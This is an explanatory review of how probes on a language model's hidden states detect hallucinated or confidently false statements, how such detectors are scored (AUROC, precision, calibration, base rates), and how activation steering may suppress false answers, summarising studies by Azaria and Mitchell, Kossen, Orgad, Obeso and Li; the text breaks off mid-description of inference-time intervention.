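# Reading a language model's internal states to detect and suppress confident falsehoods

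## Confident falsehoods, hidden states and how a detector is scored

Hallucination detection is a field of machine learning that studies how to find false or unsupported statements in a language model's output. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source text it was given. A well-known example appeared in Google's advertisement for its chatbot Bard in February 2023. A user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old, and Bard answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken such a picture in 2004, about 17 years before Webb launched. Bard made the claim fluently and without hedging, and nothing in the wording showed that it was false.

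A confident falsehood is a hallucination that the model states without hedging and to which it assigns high probability. A reader can check the wording but usually can't check the probability, which is one reason researchers examine the model's internal states.

Researchers also distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world, from groundedness, which is support by the text the model received. For example, a model summarising a patient's record might add a true statement about the disease that the record doesn't contain, which is factual but ungrounded, or repeat an error from the record, which is grounded but false. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) makes the same distinction between "factual" and "faithfulness" hallucination, and adds a third category for answers that ignore an instruction, such as a length limit.

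Leading models still often give wrong answers when a question exceeds what they have learned. AA-Omniscience measures this by testing factual recall across fields such as law, health and software engineering. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, the independent testing company that runs the benchmark, reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Both models were at their highest effort setting.

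These percentages are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's results page, gives the definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the 59% means that, of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right, it answered 59% wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is much lower and also depends on its accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate this share for two models on an earlier version of the question set. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so it was wrong on about 19% of all questions (0.51 × 37%). Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so it was wrong on about 7.5%.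 GPT-6 Astra therefore gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, and the benchmark's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, put the two models almost level, at 43 and 42.

Hallucination rates from the two versions are hard to compare. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised the ambiguous ones. Net scores fell by only 2 points on average, but individual results can change more. For example, Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is 4% on the new set. In both versions, the rate counts hesitant guesses together with confident falsehoods because it does not measure how much probability the model placed on its wrong answers.

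### Hidden states, neurons and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes the result. Both steps add their output to the list instead of replacing it. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that many researchers use because anyone can download it, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a twenty-token answer has 640 hidden states to examine. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one as the next token, and repeats the process.

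Neurons are the units of the feed-forward step. Each one computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds a multiple of its own fixed list of numbers to the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, or about 459,000 altogether. A researcher can intervene on single neurons or on the hidden state to which they all contribute.

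A hidden state may hold information that has little effect on the next token. The hope behind this line of research is that some of that information bears on whether the statement is true. The usual instrument for finding it is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and returns a probability:

P(false) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h; w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries; and b is a constant. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that hidden states had only two entries and that the probe's current settings were w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Three invented hidden states then give these results:

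| Statement | Truth | h | w·h + b | P(false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | (0.2, 1.0) | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | (1.5, 0.4) | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | false | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.3 | 0.43 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe flags Sydney, passes Canberra and misses Toronto. Geometrically, the score depends only on how far h lies along the direction w.

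Training adjusts w and b to reduce such misses. For each labelled example, gradient descent, the standard procedure, moves w by a step size times (y − P(false)) × h, where y is 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, and moves b by the same quantity without the h. One step of size 1 on the Toronto example changes w to about (2.23, −0.66) and b to about 0.07. This raises Toronto's score from 0.43 to 0.64, but it also raises the true Canberra statement's score from 0.25 to 0.47. Real training uses hundreds or thousands of examples to find the values of w and b that fit them best overall.

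Only the labels connect this procedure to truth. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, so if the false statements in the training set happen to concern obscure towns and the true ones famous capitals, w may track obscurity instead of truth. A test set with the same flaw will not expose the mistake. Real hidden states are also large enough to make overfitting easy. With 4,096 weights, a probe can typically fit 500 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. For this reason, researchers score probes on statements not used in training, and usually penalise large weights.

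The experimenter also has to choose the layer, the token (often the last one of the answer) and the source of the statements. Some studies use supplied answers, which people or another model wrote in advance and the tested model only processes. Others use generated answers, which the tested model wrote itself. Supplied answers are easier to label and balance, but generated answers are closer to the actual problem because the errors that matter in use are the model's own.

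### How to score a detector

A detector, such as a probe, is any method that scores how likely a statement is to be a hallucination. The ten statements below, with invented scores, show how the common measures work and how they can disagree.

| Statement | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey | false | 0.95 |
| Webb took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system | false | 0.85 |
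| Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso | true | 0.80 |
| Marie Curie was born in Paris | false | 0.60 |
| Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494 | true | 0.55 |
| Gold has the atomic number 79 | true | 0.40 |
| The Danube flows into the Black Sea | true | 0.30 |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | false | 0.25 |
| Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen | true | 0.15 |
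| Paris is the capital of France | true | 0.05 |

AUROC, the measure that most papers report, is the chance that the detector scores a random false statement above a random true one. Four false and six true statements make 24 pairs. The Istanbul and Webb statements each outrank all six true ones, the Curie statement outranks five, and the Great Wall statement outranks two. The detector therefore ranks 19 of the 24 pairs correctly, which is an AUROC of 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score true statements above false ones.

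AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off, but a user who has to act on the scores must choose one. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags five statements, of which three are false. Its precision, the share of flagged statements that are false, is therefore 60%. Its recall, the share of false statements it catches, is three out of four, or 75%. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 increases precision to 100% but reduces recall to 25%.

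Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The five highest scores average 0.75, but 60% of those statements are false, so the detector overstates the probability of falsehood in that range. The five lowest average 0.23, close to the observed 20%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size; here it is 0.09. Ranking and calibration can change independently. If the detector's designer halved every score, the AUROC would stay at 0.79 because the order would not change, but the scores would then understate how often the statements are false.

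The base rate, the share of false statements in the material, has the largest practical effect and gets the least attention. It is 40% in the table. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same detector catches three quarters of the false statements and wrongly flags a third of the true ones. In 1,000 statements at that base rate, it flags 300 of the 400 false statements and 200 of the 600 true ones, which gives the same 60% precision. If only 4% of the statements are false, it catches 30 of 40 and wrongly flags 320 of 960, so its precision falls below 9%, although its recall and AUROC are unchanged.

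Such shifts occur in practice. Cherif tested four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions in each of three domains, and found that the base rate of hallucination varied 37-fold between domains. Each domain had only 200 responses, so even if every response in the worst domain was a hallucination, the best domain had at most about five, which makes its AUROC very uncertain.

### Detectors that need no internal access

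A probe is worth using only if it improves on simpler methods that use just the model's output. Of these, token probability takes the least computation. The model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and the detector treats improbable answers as suspect. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, their product is 0.48. Since products shrink as answers grow longer, many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.83 here. Both scores mix uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the fact. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model may consistently answer Canberra but divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which makes each version score lower than it should.

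A detector can also ask the model whether its answer is right and use its reply, or the probability it assigns to the word "true", as the score. Cherif found this self-evaluation to be the best of six methods across all domains combined, with an AUROC of 0.688. That is well above chance, but the method still misorders about three in ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. A related approach, LLM-as-judge, uses a second model to check the answer, which costs more, and the judge can hallucinate too.

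Repeated sampling assumes that a model with solid knowledge will give the same answer each time, while a guess will vary. In the self-consistency method, as Cherif implements it, the model answers the same question five times with some randomness, and the detector splits each answer into separate claims. For each pair of answers, it divides the number of shared claims by the number of distinct claims across the two. Two answers with three claims each, two of them shared, score 2/4, or 0.5. The detector treats low agreement as a sign of hallucination, and it reached an AUROC of 0.638.

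Semantic entropy, which Cherif credits to Kuhn and colleagues, refines the idea by comparing meanings instead of words. The procedure has three steps. The model first answers the question several times. A second model then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning; the usual test is whether each of two answers implies the other. The detector finally computes the entropy over the groups,

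SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers (or of probability) in group c. Suppose ten samples contain five versions of "Canberra", three of "Sydney" and two of "Melbourne". The semantic entropy is then 1.03. If the ten answers were ten different sentences that all meant Canberra, entropy over the exact wording would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, while semantic entropy would correctly be zero.

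But semantic entropy would also be zero if all ten answers meant Sydney. It cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time, whether the model has absorbed a common misconception or keeps making the same wrong guess. Token probability misses confident falsehoods by definition, because these are the false statements to which the model gives high probability. These methods are best suited to errors about which the model is uncertain. The strongest reason to read hidden states is that they may hold some trace of the errors the model makes confidently.

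A second reason to use a probe is that it takes less computation. Sampling ten answers takes ten times the computation of generating one, and grouping them by meaning can add up to 45 comparisons. A probe needs one pass through the model and one weighted sum, so some researchers have trained probes to predict semantic entropy.

How well output-based methods work also depends on the model. In Cherif's test, three of the six methods, including semantic entropy and LLM-as-judge, gave higher hallucination scores to correct responses than to wrong ones. Small models and five samples per question may explain part of this reversal. A user who assumed that higher scores meant wrong answers would have discarded the better ones, and only a check against labelled examples from the same model would have revealed the mistake. After a correction to its scores, semantic entropy had the best calibration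 of the six, with an expected calibration error of 0.083.

### Two meanings of suppression

Once a detector has flagged a statement, somebody has to decide what to do about it, and the word "suppress" covers two very different outcomes. In the intended sense, it means suppressing the false answer or the internal activity that drives it. A system can withhold the answer, or it can change the hidden state while the model runs, a technique known as steering. A simple form of steering removes from h whatever lies along the probe's direction w:

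h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

For the Sydney statement in the toy example, w·h is 2.6 and w·w is 5, so h′ is (0.46, 0.92). The probe's score must fall, in this case from 0.89 to 0.38, because the calculation removes the quantity that the probe measures. Only an experiment on the model's output can show whether the model will now answer "Canberra" or decline to answer.

The other sense of "suppression" is weakening the model's own uncertainty signal. Some internal activity appears to track whether the model has a basis for an answer and to make it hedge or decline when it has none. If an intervention weakens that activity, the model answers questions it would otherwise have declined, and its answers sound more assured. Researchers have deliberately produced errors this way by switching off features linked to uncertainty.

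A careless intervention can suppress a model's doubt instead of its falsehoods. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may have found a direction that encodes doubt, because models are more often in doubt when they are wrong. The probe would work reasonably well as a detector, but removing that direction would remove the doubt and leave the error in place. Judged by the probe's score alone, the intervention would appear to have succeeded. Steering toward refusal can instead suppress correct answers along with wrong ones. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero but is useless. Any claim to have suppressed hallucination therefore needs at least two figures, the fall in wrong answers and the change in right ones.

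### Where the main views part

Researchers draw four main conclusions from this work. Some hold that a model's hidden states often distinguish true statements from false ones even when its output does not, and that a simple probe can detect the difference. Others also argue that specific activations help cause false answers, so reducing them will make the model more truthful. A third group takes a more practical approach. Instead of adjusting activations directly, they use the detector's score to withhold answers, correct them or retrain the model, and an imperfect detector may be good enough for this. Sceptics reply that probes respond to familiarity or uncertainty, which correlate with falsehood in most test sets but are distinct from it.

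The disagreement is about three questions: whether high benchmark scores reflect real detection or regularities in how researchers assembled the test, whether a detector trained in one domain, such as geography, still works in another, such as medicine, and whether it still works when the prompt misleads or pressures the model. A probe that tracks something close to truth should keep working when the subject changes or the prompt is misleading. A probe that tracks familiarity should fail on obscure truths and popular misconceptions, which in the table of ten statements are the entries on Ouagadougou and the Great Wall, respectively.

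## The case that a model's hidden states reveal its false statements

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives three reasons why a model that has absorbed a fact may still get it wrong, writing a statement that its own hidden states mark as false. First, a model writes one token at a time and can't take any back. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is a likely continuation because Pluto was long the smallest planet. Few true endings remain after that, and GPT-4 finished the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is one of the two largest. Second, a true answer may have many wordings that split the probability between them, so one false wording can be more likely than any of the true ones. Third, many systems choose tokens partly at random and sometimes pick a bad one.

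They also expected the hidden states to contain some trace of the error, because the truth of a sentence affects what comes next. A text that contains "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to continue with a statement that this is an old misconception, while one that contains the true version is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that predicts such continuations well has to distinguish the two cases somehow.

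To test whether a model's hidden states reveal its false statements, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. They wrote most of the true statements from reference tables and made the false ones by swapping in a value from another row, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34. They ran each statement through two models, Meta's OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the last token's hidden state at five of the 32 layers. Their detector, SAPLMA, is a small neural network with three layers of units, whereas a linear probe computes a single weighted sum. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

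At the best of the five layers, SAPLMA classified 71% of statements correctly with OPT and 83% with Llama 2, compared with about 50% for guessing. Llama 2's results ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When the researchers asked OPT to label the statements, with several labelled examples in the prompt, it averaged 54%. The probability OPT gave a sentence was no better a guide to its truth. For example, OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but SAPLMA put the chance of truth at 3% for the first and 62% for the second. This is one of a few hand-picked examples, but a detector that measured only familiarity should fail on popular misconceptions like this one.

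These statements were all supplied to the model. SAPLMA did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself and three people had checked. With a cut-off of 0.5, its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and it classified about 70% of the sentences as true. Tuning the cut-off on some of the new sentences raised accuracy to between 65% and 71%, so much of the problem was calibration, but the best AUROC was still only 0.76.

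### Generated answers and the token that carries the signal

Later studies trained on the model's own answers, which don't come with truth labels. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided the need for such labels. For each question, they stored the hidden state from one answer, sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They then split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, choosing the threshold that kept the values in each group as close as possible to that group's mean. Finally, they trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the stored hidden state.

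Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low, with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 across models and datasets. They did only slightly worse when they read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The researchers then used the same scores to detect wrong answers on datasets left out of training. The scores beat those of probes trained directly on correctness by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, but did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to read because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world and on noisy labels. Like semantic entropy, the probes tend to miss errors that a model repeats every time.

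Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used correctness labels and found that earlier work had often read the wrong token. They had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets freely, in full sentences, and trained linear probes at every layer and many token positions. The probes predicted correctness well just after the question, less well as the model wrote, and best at what they call the exact answer tokens. Changing these tokens would change whether the answer is correct, as with "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A language model locates these tokens in a second pass.

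The table gives AUROC figures for one of the models, Mistral 7B Instruct. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Math contains math problems, and Winobias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person when that contradicts a stereotype.

| Detector | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
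| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe at the end of the question can only estimate whether the model is likely to answer correctly. That estimate can be useful, as in *FacLens* (2025), which predicts wrong answers from the question's hidden states alone and carries over between models. But such a probe rates every answer the model might write the same. The higher scores at the answer token suggest that the hidden state there holds information about the particular answer.

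Orgad and colleagues tested this more directly by sampling 30 answers to each question and having the probe choose the one it scored as most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose on all three datasets they examined, and by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or gave both about equally often. Because all 30 answers respond to the same question, the probe can't base its choice on the question's difficulty or the obscurity of its subject. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still usually produce another. But the largest gains came in categories defined by the model's usual answer being wrong, and the gain was minimal where the model was already mostly right.

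The same study is less encouraging about confident falsehoods. The researchers trained further probes to predict how a model would behave over 30 samples. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The second task is harder than ordinary detection because it requires separating repeated errors from other errors as well as from correct answers. Still, sampling methods miss repeated errors, and these were the errors the probes identified least well. Orgad and colleagues also found that their probes transferred poorly between datasets that require different skills.

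### Labelling long answers entity by entity

A one-sentence answer can be judged as a whole, but a longer one may mix correct details with invented ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) set out to score each detail as the model writes it. They concentrated on entities such as names, dates, places and citations because these occupy a definite stretch of tokens, whereas a claim may be spread across a sentence and is complete only at the end.

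Their procedure has four steps. They first collect prompts that produce detailed answers. They take 2,280 from LongFact, an existing set, and write about ten times as many for a new set, LongFact++, which covers specialised topics, biographies, landmark court cases and requests for citations. They also instruct the model under study to include as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which encourages errors. The model then answers each prompt.

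Next, Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model with web search, extracts the entities from each answer and labels each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. An entity must be correct in context as well as real, so a real judge named in the wrong case counts as an error. The researchers discard any extracted entity that they can't match to the original text, because the labelling model sometimes invents passages. Every token in an entity takes that entity's label, and a probe learns to predict the labels from the hidden states.

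Because the results depend on the labels, the researchers checked them. A person who independently verified 50 entities agreed with the labelling model on 84% of them. In a controlled test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labelling model caught 81% of them while wrongly flagging 16% of the unchanged entities. The test labels come from the same process, so even a perfect detector would probably score below 1.0. The researchers also count "insufficient information" as hallucination, so a true but obscure detail that leaves no trace online is labelled false. This gives a probe some reward for detecting obscurity.

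### Training the probe

The simplest version is a linear probe of the kind described earlier, applied to every token at a layer 95% of the way through the model. For the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, that is layer 30. Training takes more care, because most tokens in a false entity are innocent. In "born in 2002", where the correct year is 2001, only the last digits are wrong, and a probe penalised for giving "born" a low score would learn the wrong lesson. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

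L = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities. The probe's score for token i is pᵢ, and yᵢ and yₛ are the labels of the token and the entity. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It equals −ln p if the label is "false" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "true". The weight wᵢ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because tokens outside entities greatly outnumber those inside.

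Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token penalties add up to 5.91, nearly all of it from the three tokens that contain no error. The entity penalty depends only on the highest score and is 0.11. If the year were correct, the entity penalty would be 2.30, and the probe could reduce it only by lowering the highest score. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one in each entity.

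The stronger version adds LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which trains small corrections to the model's own weights. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, if the thin matrices were 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, LoRA would train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The corrections apply in every layer before the probe, so they can reshape the hidden states to make errors easier to separate.

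A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, so its success shows that the information was already present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A LoRA probe also trains the model to detect errors, so part of its advantage may come from computation that the original model did not perform. The claim that hidden states reveal false statements therefore rests on the linear results, though someone who only wants a good detector may reasonably prefer LoRA.

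### Results on long answers, trivia and mathematics

Obeso and colleagues focused on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and trained their probes on about 25,000 answers written by five models. They compared the probes with several output-based methods, two of which appear below with their AUROC figures. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The training data did not include HealthBench, a set of medical questions, or MATH, a set of mathematical problems.

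| Test set | Model | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.604 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
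| MATH | 8B | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.793 | 0.689 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, the linear probe beats semantic entropy by between 0.13 and 0.27, and the advantage is as large on the unseen medical questions as on LongFact. Some of this gap may arise because semantic entropy is poorly suited to long text. To score an entity, the researchers cut the answer off just before it, sample ten continuations and measure how much they differ in meaning. If a biography could truthfully continue with any of several prizes, the continuations will differ even when they are all correct. Semantic entropy does much better on trivia questions, which usually have one correct answer.

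The trivia score of 0.983 is not an estimate of performance on ordinary trivia. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This gives clean labels but removes the questions that the model got right only some of the time. With the 8B model, token entropy beat the linear probe on this set with much less effort.

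The result on the MATH benchmark is the most interesting for the wider argument. The researchers had trained the probes on trivia answers and on names, dates and other details in long factual answers. Mathematical solutions contain no such entities, so the researchers scored each solution by the highest score the probe gave to any of its tokens. The linear probe still separated right solutions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.845 on the 8B model and 0.864 on the 70B model. Obeso and colleagues infer that the probes may have picked up a broader signal of correctness than the one they were trained on. But semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on the 8B model, so a general signal of uncertainty could account for much of the result there. On the 70B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.07 higher than that of semantic entropy, which is harder to explain that way.

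The researchers also asked the models whether a sentence contained a hallucination. This worked fairly well for trivia, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, but the AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.68 for sentences from long answers. Training the models to answer this question improved the scores only slightly. These results support the view that hidden states contain information about errors that doesn't readily appear in the models' answers, although a better prompt or some written reasoning before the reply might narrow the gap between the two.

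An AUROC of 0.9 still leaves many mistakes. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe on the 70B model catches 72% of the false ones in LongFact, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 39% for semantic entropy. If a fifth of the entities in a document were false, about 64% of the LoRA probe's flags would be correct. These figures cover only the entities that the labelling model extracted. Many errors assert a false relation between two real things. Obeso and colleagues list these errors among the method's main limitations and consider the method too unreliable for practical deployment.

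*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han et al., 2025) makes a similar case with larger models. It compares a lightweight probe, applied to the hidden states from a single long answer, with methods that sample many answers, using open models of up to 405 billion parameters. The probe was competitive with those methods while using as little as a hundredth of the computation. It also worked on text from other models when a smaller open model processed that text and supplied the hidden states. This means it can be used on text from models offered only through an online service, which don't expose their hidden states.

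### Choices that change the score

Two teams can probe the same model and get different results because they chose different layers. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, the probe for Llama 2 was 83% accurate at the middle layer and 71% at the last. For OPT, the 20th layer worked best on supplied statements but the 28th worked best on sentences the model had written, and they had no explanation for the change. Kossen and colleagues found that late layers worked best for short answers, while intermediate layers were more often best for long ones. They suggest that the last layers mainly select the next token, which in a long sentence may depend on grammar.

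No rule for choosing a layer works everywhere, but a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test score will overstate the detector's performance. Choosing the layer on separate data, as Orgad and colleagues did, avoids this. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which argues that simple probes suffice for this task, combines layers by cross-validation and finds that this recovers the performance lost by choosing one layer by rule of thumb.

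A detector that scores every token also needs a way to combine, or pool, the scores. The mean dilutes the high score of a single wrong digit in a long citation. The maximum preserves that score, but it gives longer passages more chances to score high by accident. This risk is small for the entities in LongFact++, half of which have five tokens or fewer. It is greater for MATH, where the maximum is taken over an entire solution and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Some of a detector's measured performance on MATH could therefore come from solution length.

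Training penalties, such as the one on a linear probe's large weights, are called regularisation. For a LoRA probe, regularisation also has to protect the model's ordinary behaviour. In the 8B model, LoRA without a penalty raised detection on LongFact from 0.854 to 0.894, but the altered model's responses won only 36% of comparisons with the original's, as judged by GPT-4.1. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71% to 63%. Obeso and colleagues then added a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's token probabilities have moved from the original's. At a suitable strength, detection was 0.890, the altered model won 53% of comparisons and its MMLU score recovered fully. The LoRA figures in the table above come from a weaker penalty, under which the 8B model won only 34% of comparisons, so a user would probably accept slightly lower detection to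 get a better model.

The number of labels seems to matter less than their source. Linear probes on three other models, each trained on just 2,000 labelled long answers, scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on LongFact, not far below the probes on the main models, which had about 25,000. But probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, however many trivia questions they had. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on trivia. This is inconvenient for anyone building a detector, because trivia is much cheaper to label.

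### Whether the probe has learned the task by itself

A high score does not prove that the model had already worked out what is true, because a probe with enough capacity might compute the answer itself from the information about the text in the hidden states. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the earlier literature as showing that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property computable from the input, so accuracy is informative only in comparison with a stated control.

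The best-known control comes from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who in 2019 proposed training the same probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 88% on random ones, its success shows mainly that it can fit almost any set of labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which is not about hallucination, found a similar problem when it tried to read the colours of objects from the hidden states of six models. On every model, the probe ranked the right colour among its top ten answers at least 82% of the time, but control probes did as well or better. The data contained only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by ranking common colour words highly whatever the object.

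Azaria and Mitchell ran a version of this control on SAPLMA. The network reached 86.4% accuracy on its training statements with the real labels and 62.5% with randomly shuffled ones. They conclude that it lacks the capacity to memorise the data and must be using some real pattern. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the network has about a million weights for some 5,000 statements and trained for only five passes through the data. With longer training, it might well have memorised the random labels too. Their test on an unseen topic is better evidence against memorisation, because memorising facts about cities doesn't help the network classify statements about chemical elements.

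As a further control, Azaria and Mitchell tested whether the wording of the statements was enough to tell true from false. They trained an identical network on the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The network's accuracy averaged 54%, close to guessing, so the wording probably contains no simple clue to whether a statement is true. BERT had also learned far fewer facts than the larger models, so the result is consistent with a detector relying on what the underlying model has learned.

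Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe's score would change when they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The passages raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and reduced its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, previously concentrated around 0.9, also fell, even though its training had included no such passages. This suggests that the probe had learned more than which questions are difficult. The researchers also found that the probe performed suspiciously well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even in early layers. They traced this to the set's many yes-or-no questions, which allow few distinct answers and so tend to have low entropy. The probe could therefore use a shortcut, performing well just by recognising the form of the question.

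Obeso and colleagues tested whether a detector depends on the model that wrote the text. When each of their five models processed the others' answers, detection was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its level on the model's own answers. Detectors built on larger models did better throughout. These results are useful for monitoring closed models. However, a detector that reads another model's answer has no access to the hidden states that produced it, so it must be judging the text with what its own model has learned. The result therefore supports the claim that hidden states carry information about whether a statement is true, but gives much less support to the idea that a detector works by finding a sign, in the hidden states of the model writing the statement, that the statement is false. A classifier of similar size that sees only the text would help to separate these explanations, but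 the study's baselines were measures of uncertainty and the model's own evaluation of its answers.

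## The case for suppressing the activations linked to false answers

Detecting a false statement doesn't change what the model writes, so some researchers edit the activations linked to false answers. They argue from evidence that a model's hidden states can favour the right answer even when its output is wrong. If particular activations push the output towards a wrong answer, weakening them should let the model give the right one. The edit adds almost no computation when the model runs, and a user can turn it up, down or off. It also needs no retraining, unlike methods that use a probe's score as a training reward. Finally, editing activations can show whether they help to produce false answers, whereas a probe shows only that they accompany them.

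### Steering as arithmetic on hidden states

The simplest form of steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state h as the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is a direction and α sets how far to move along it. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to find a direction that makes the output more truthful.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early experiment of this kind in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They tested LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Probes classified supplied answers as true or false about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model wrote true answers. The comparison favors the probes, which could score 50% by guessing, but it suggested that the model was not using all the information it held.

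The method edits attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention step. LLaMA 7B has 1,024 of them. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head's output at the last token of an answer. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, they subtracted the average output on false answers from the average on true answers and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction θ. As the model generates each token, the method adds ασθ to the head's output, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ and α sets the size of the shift.

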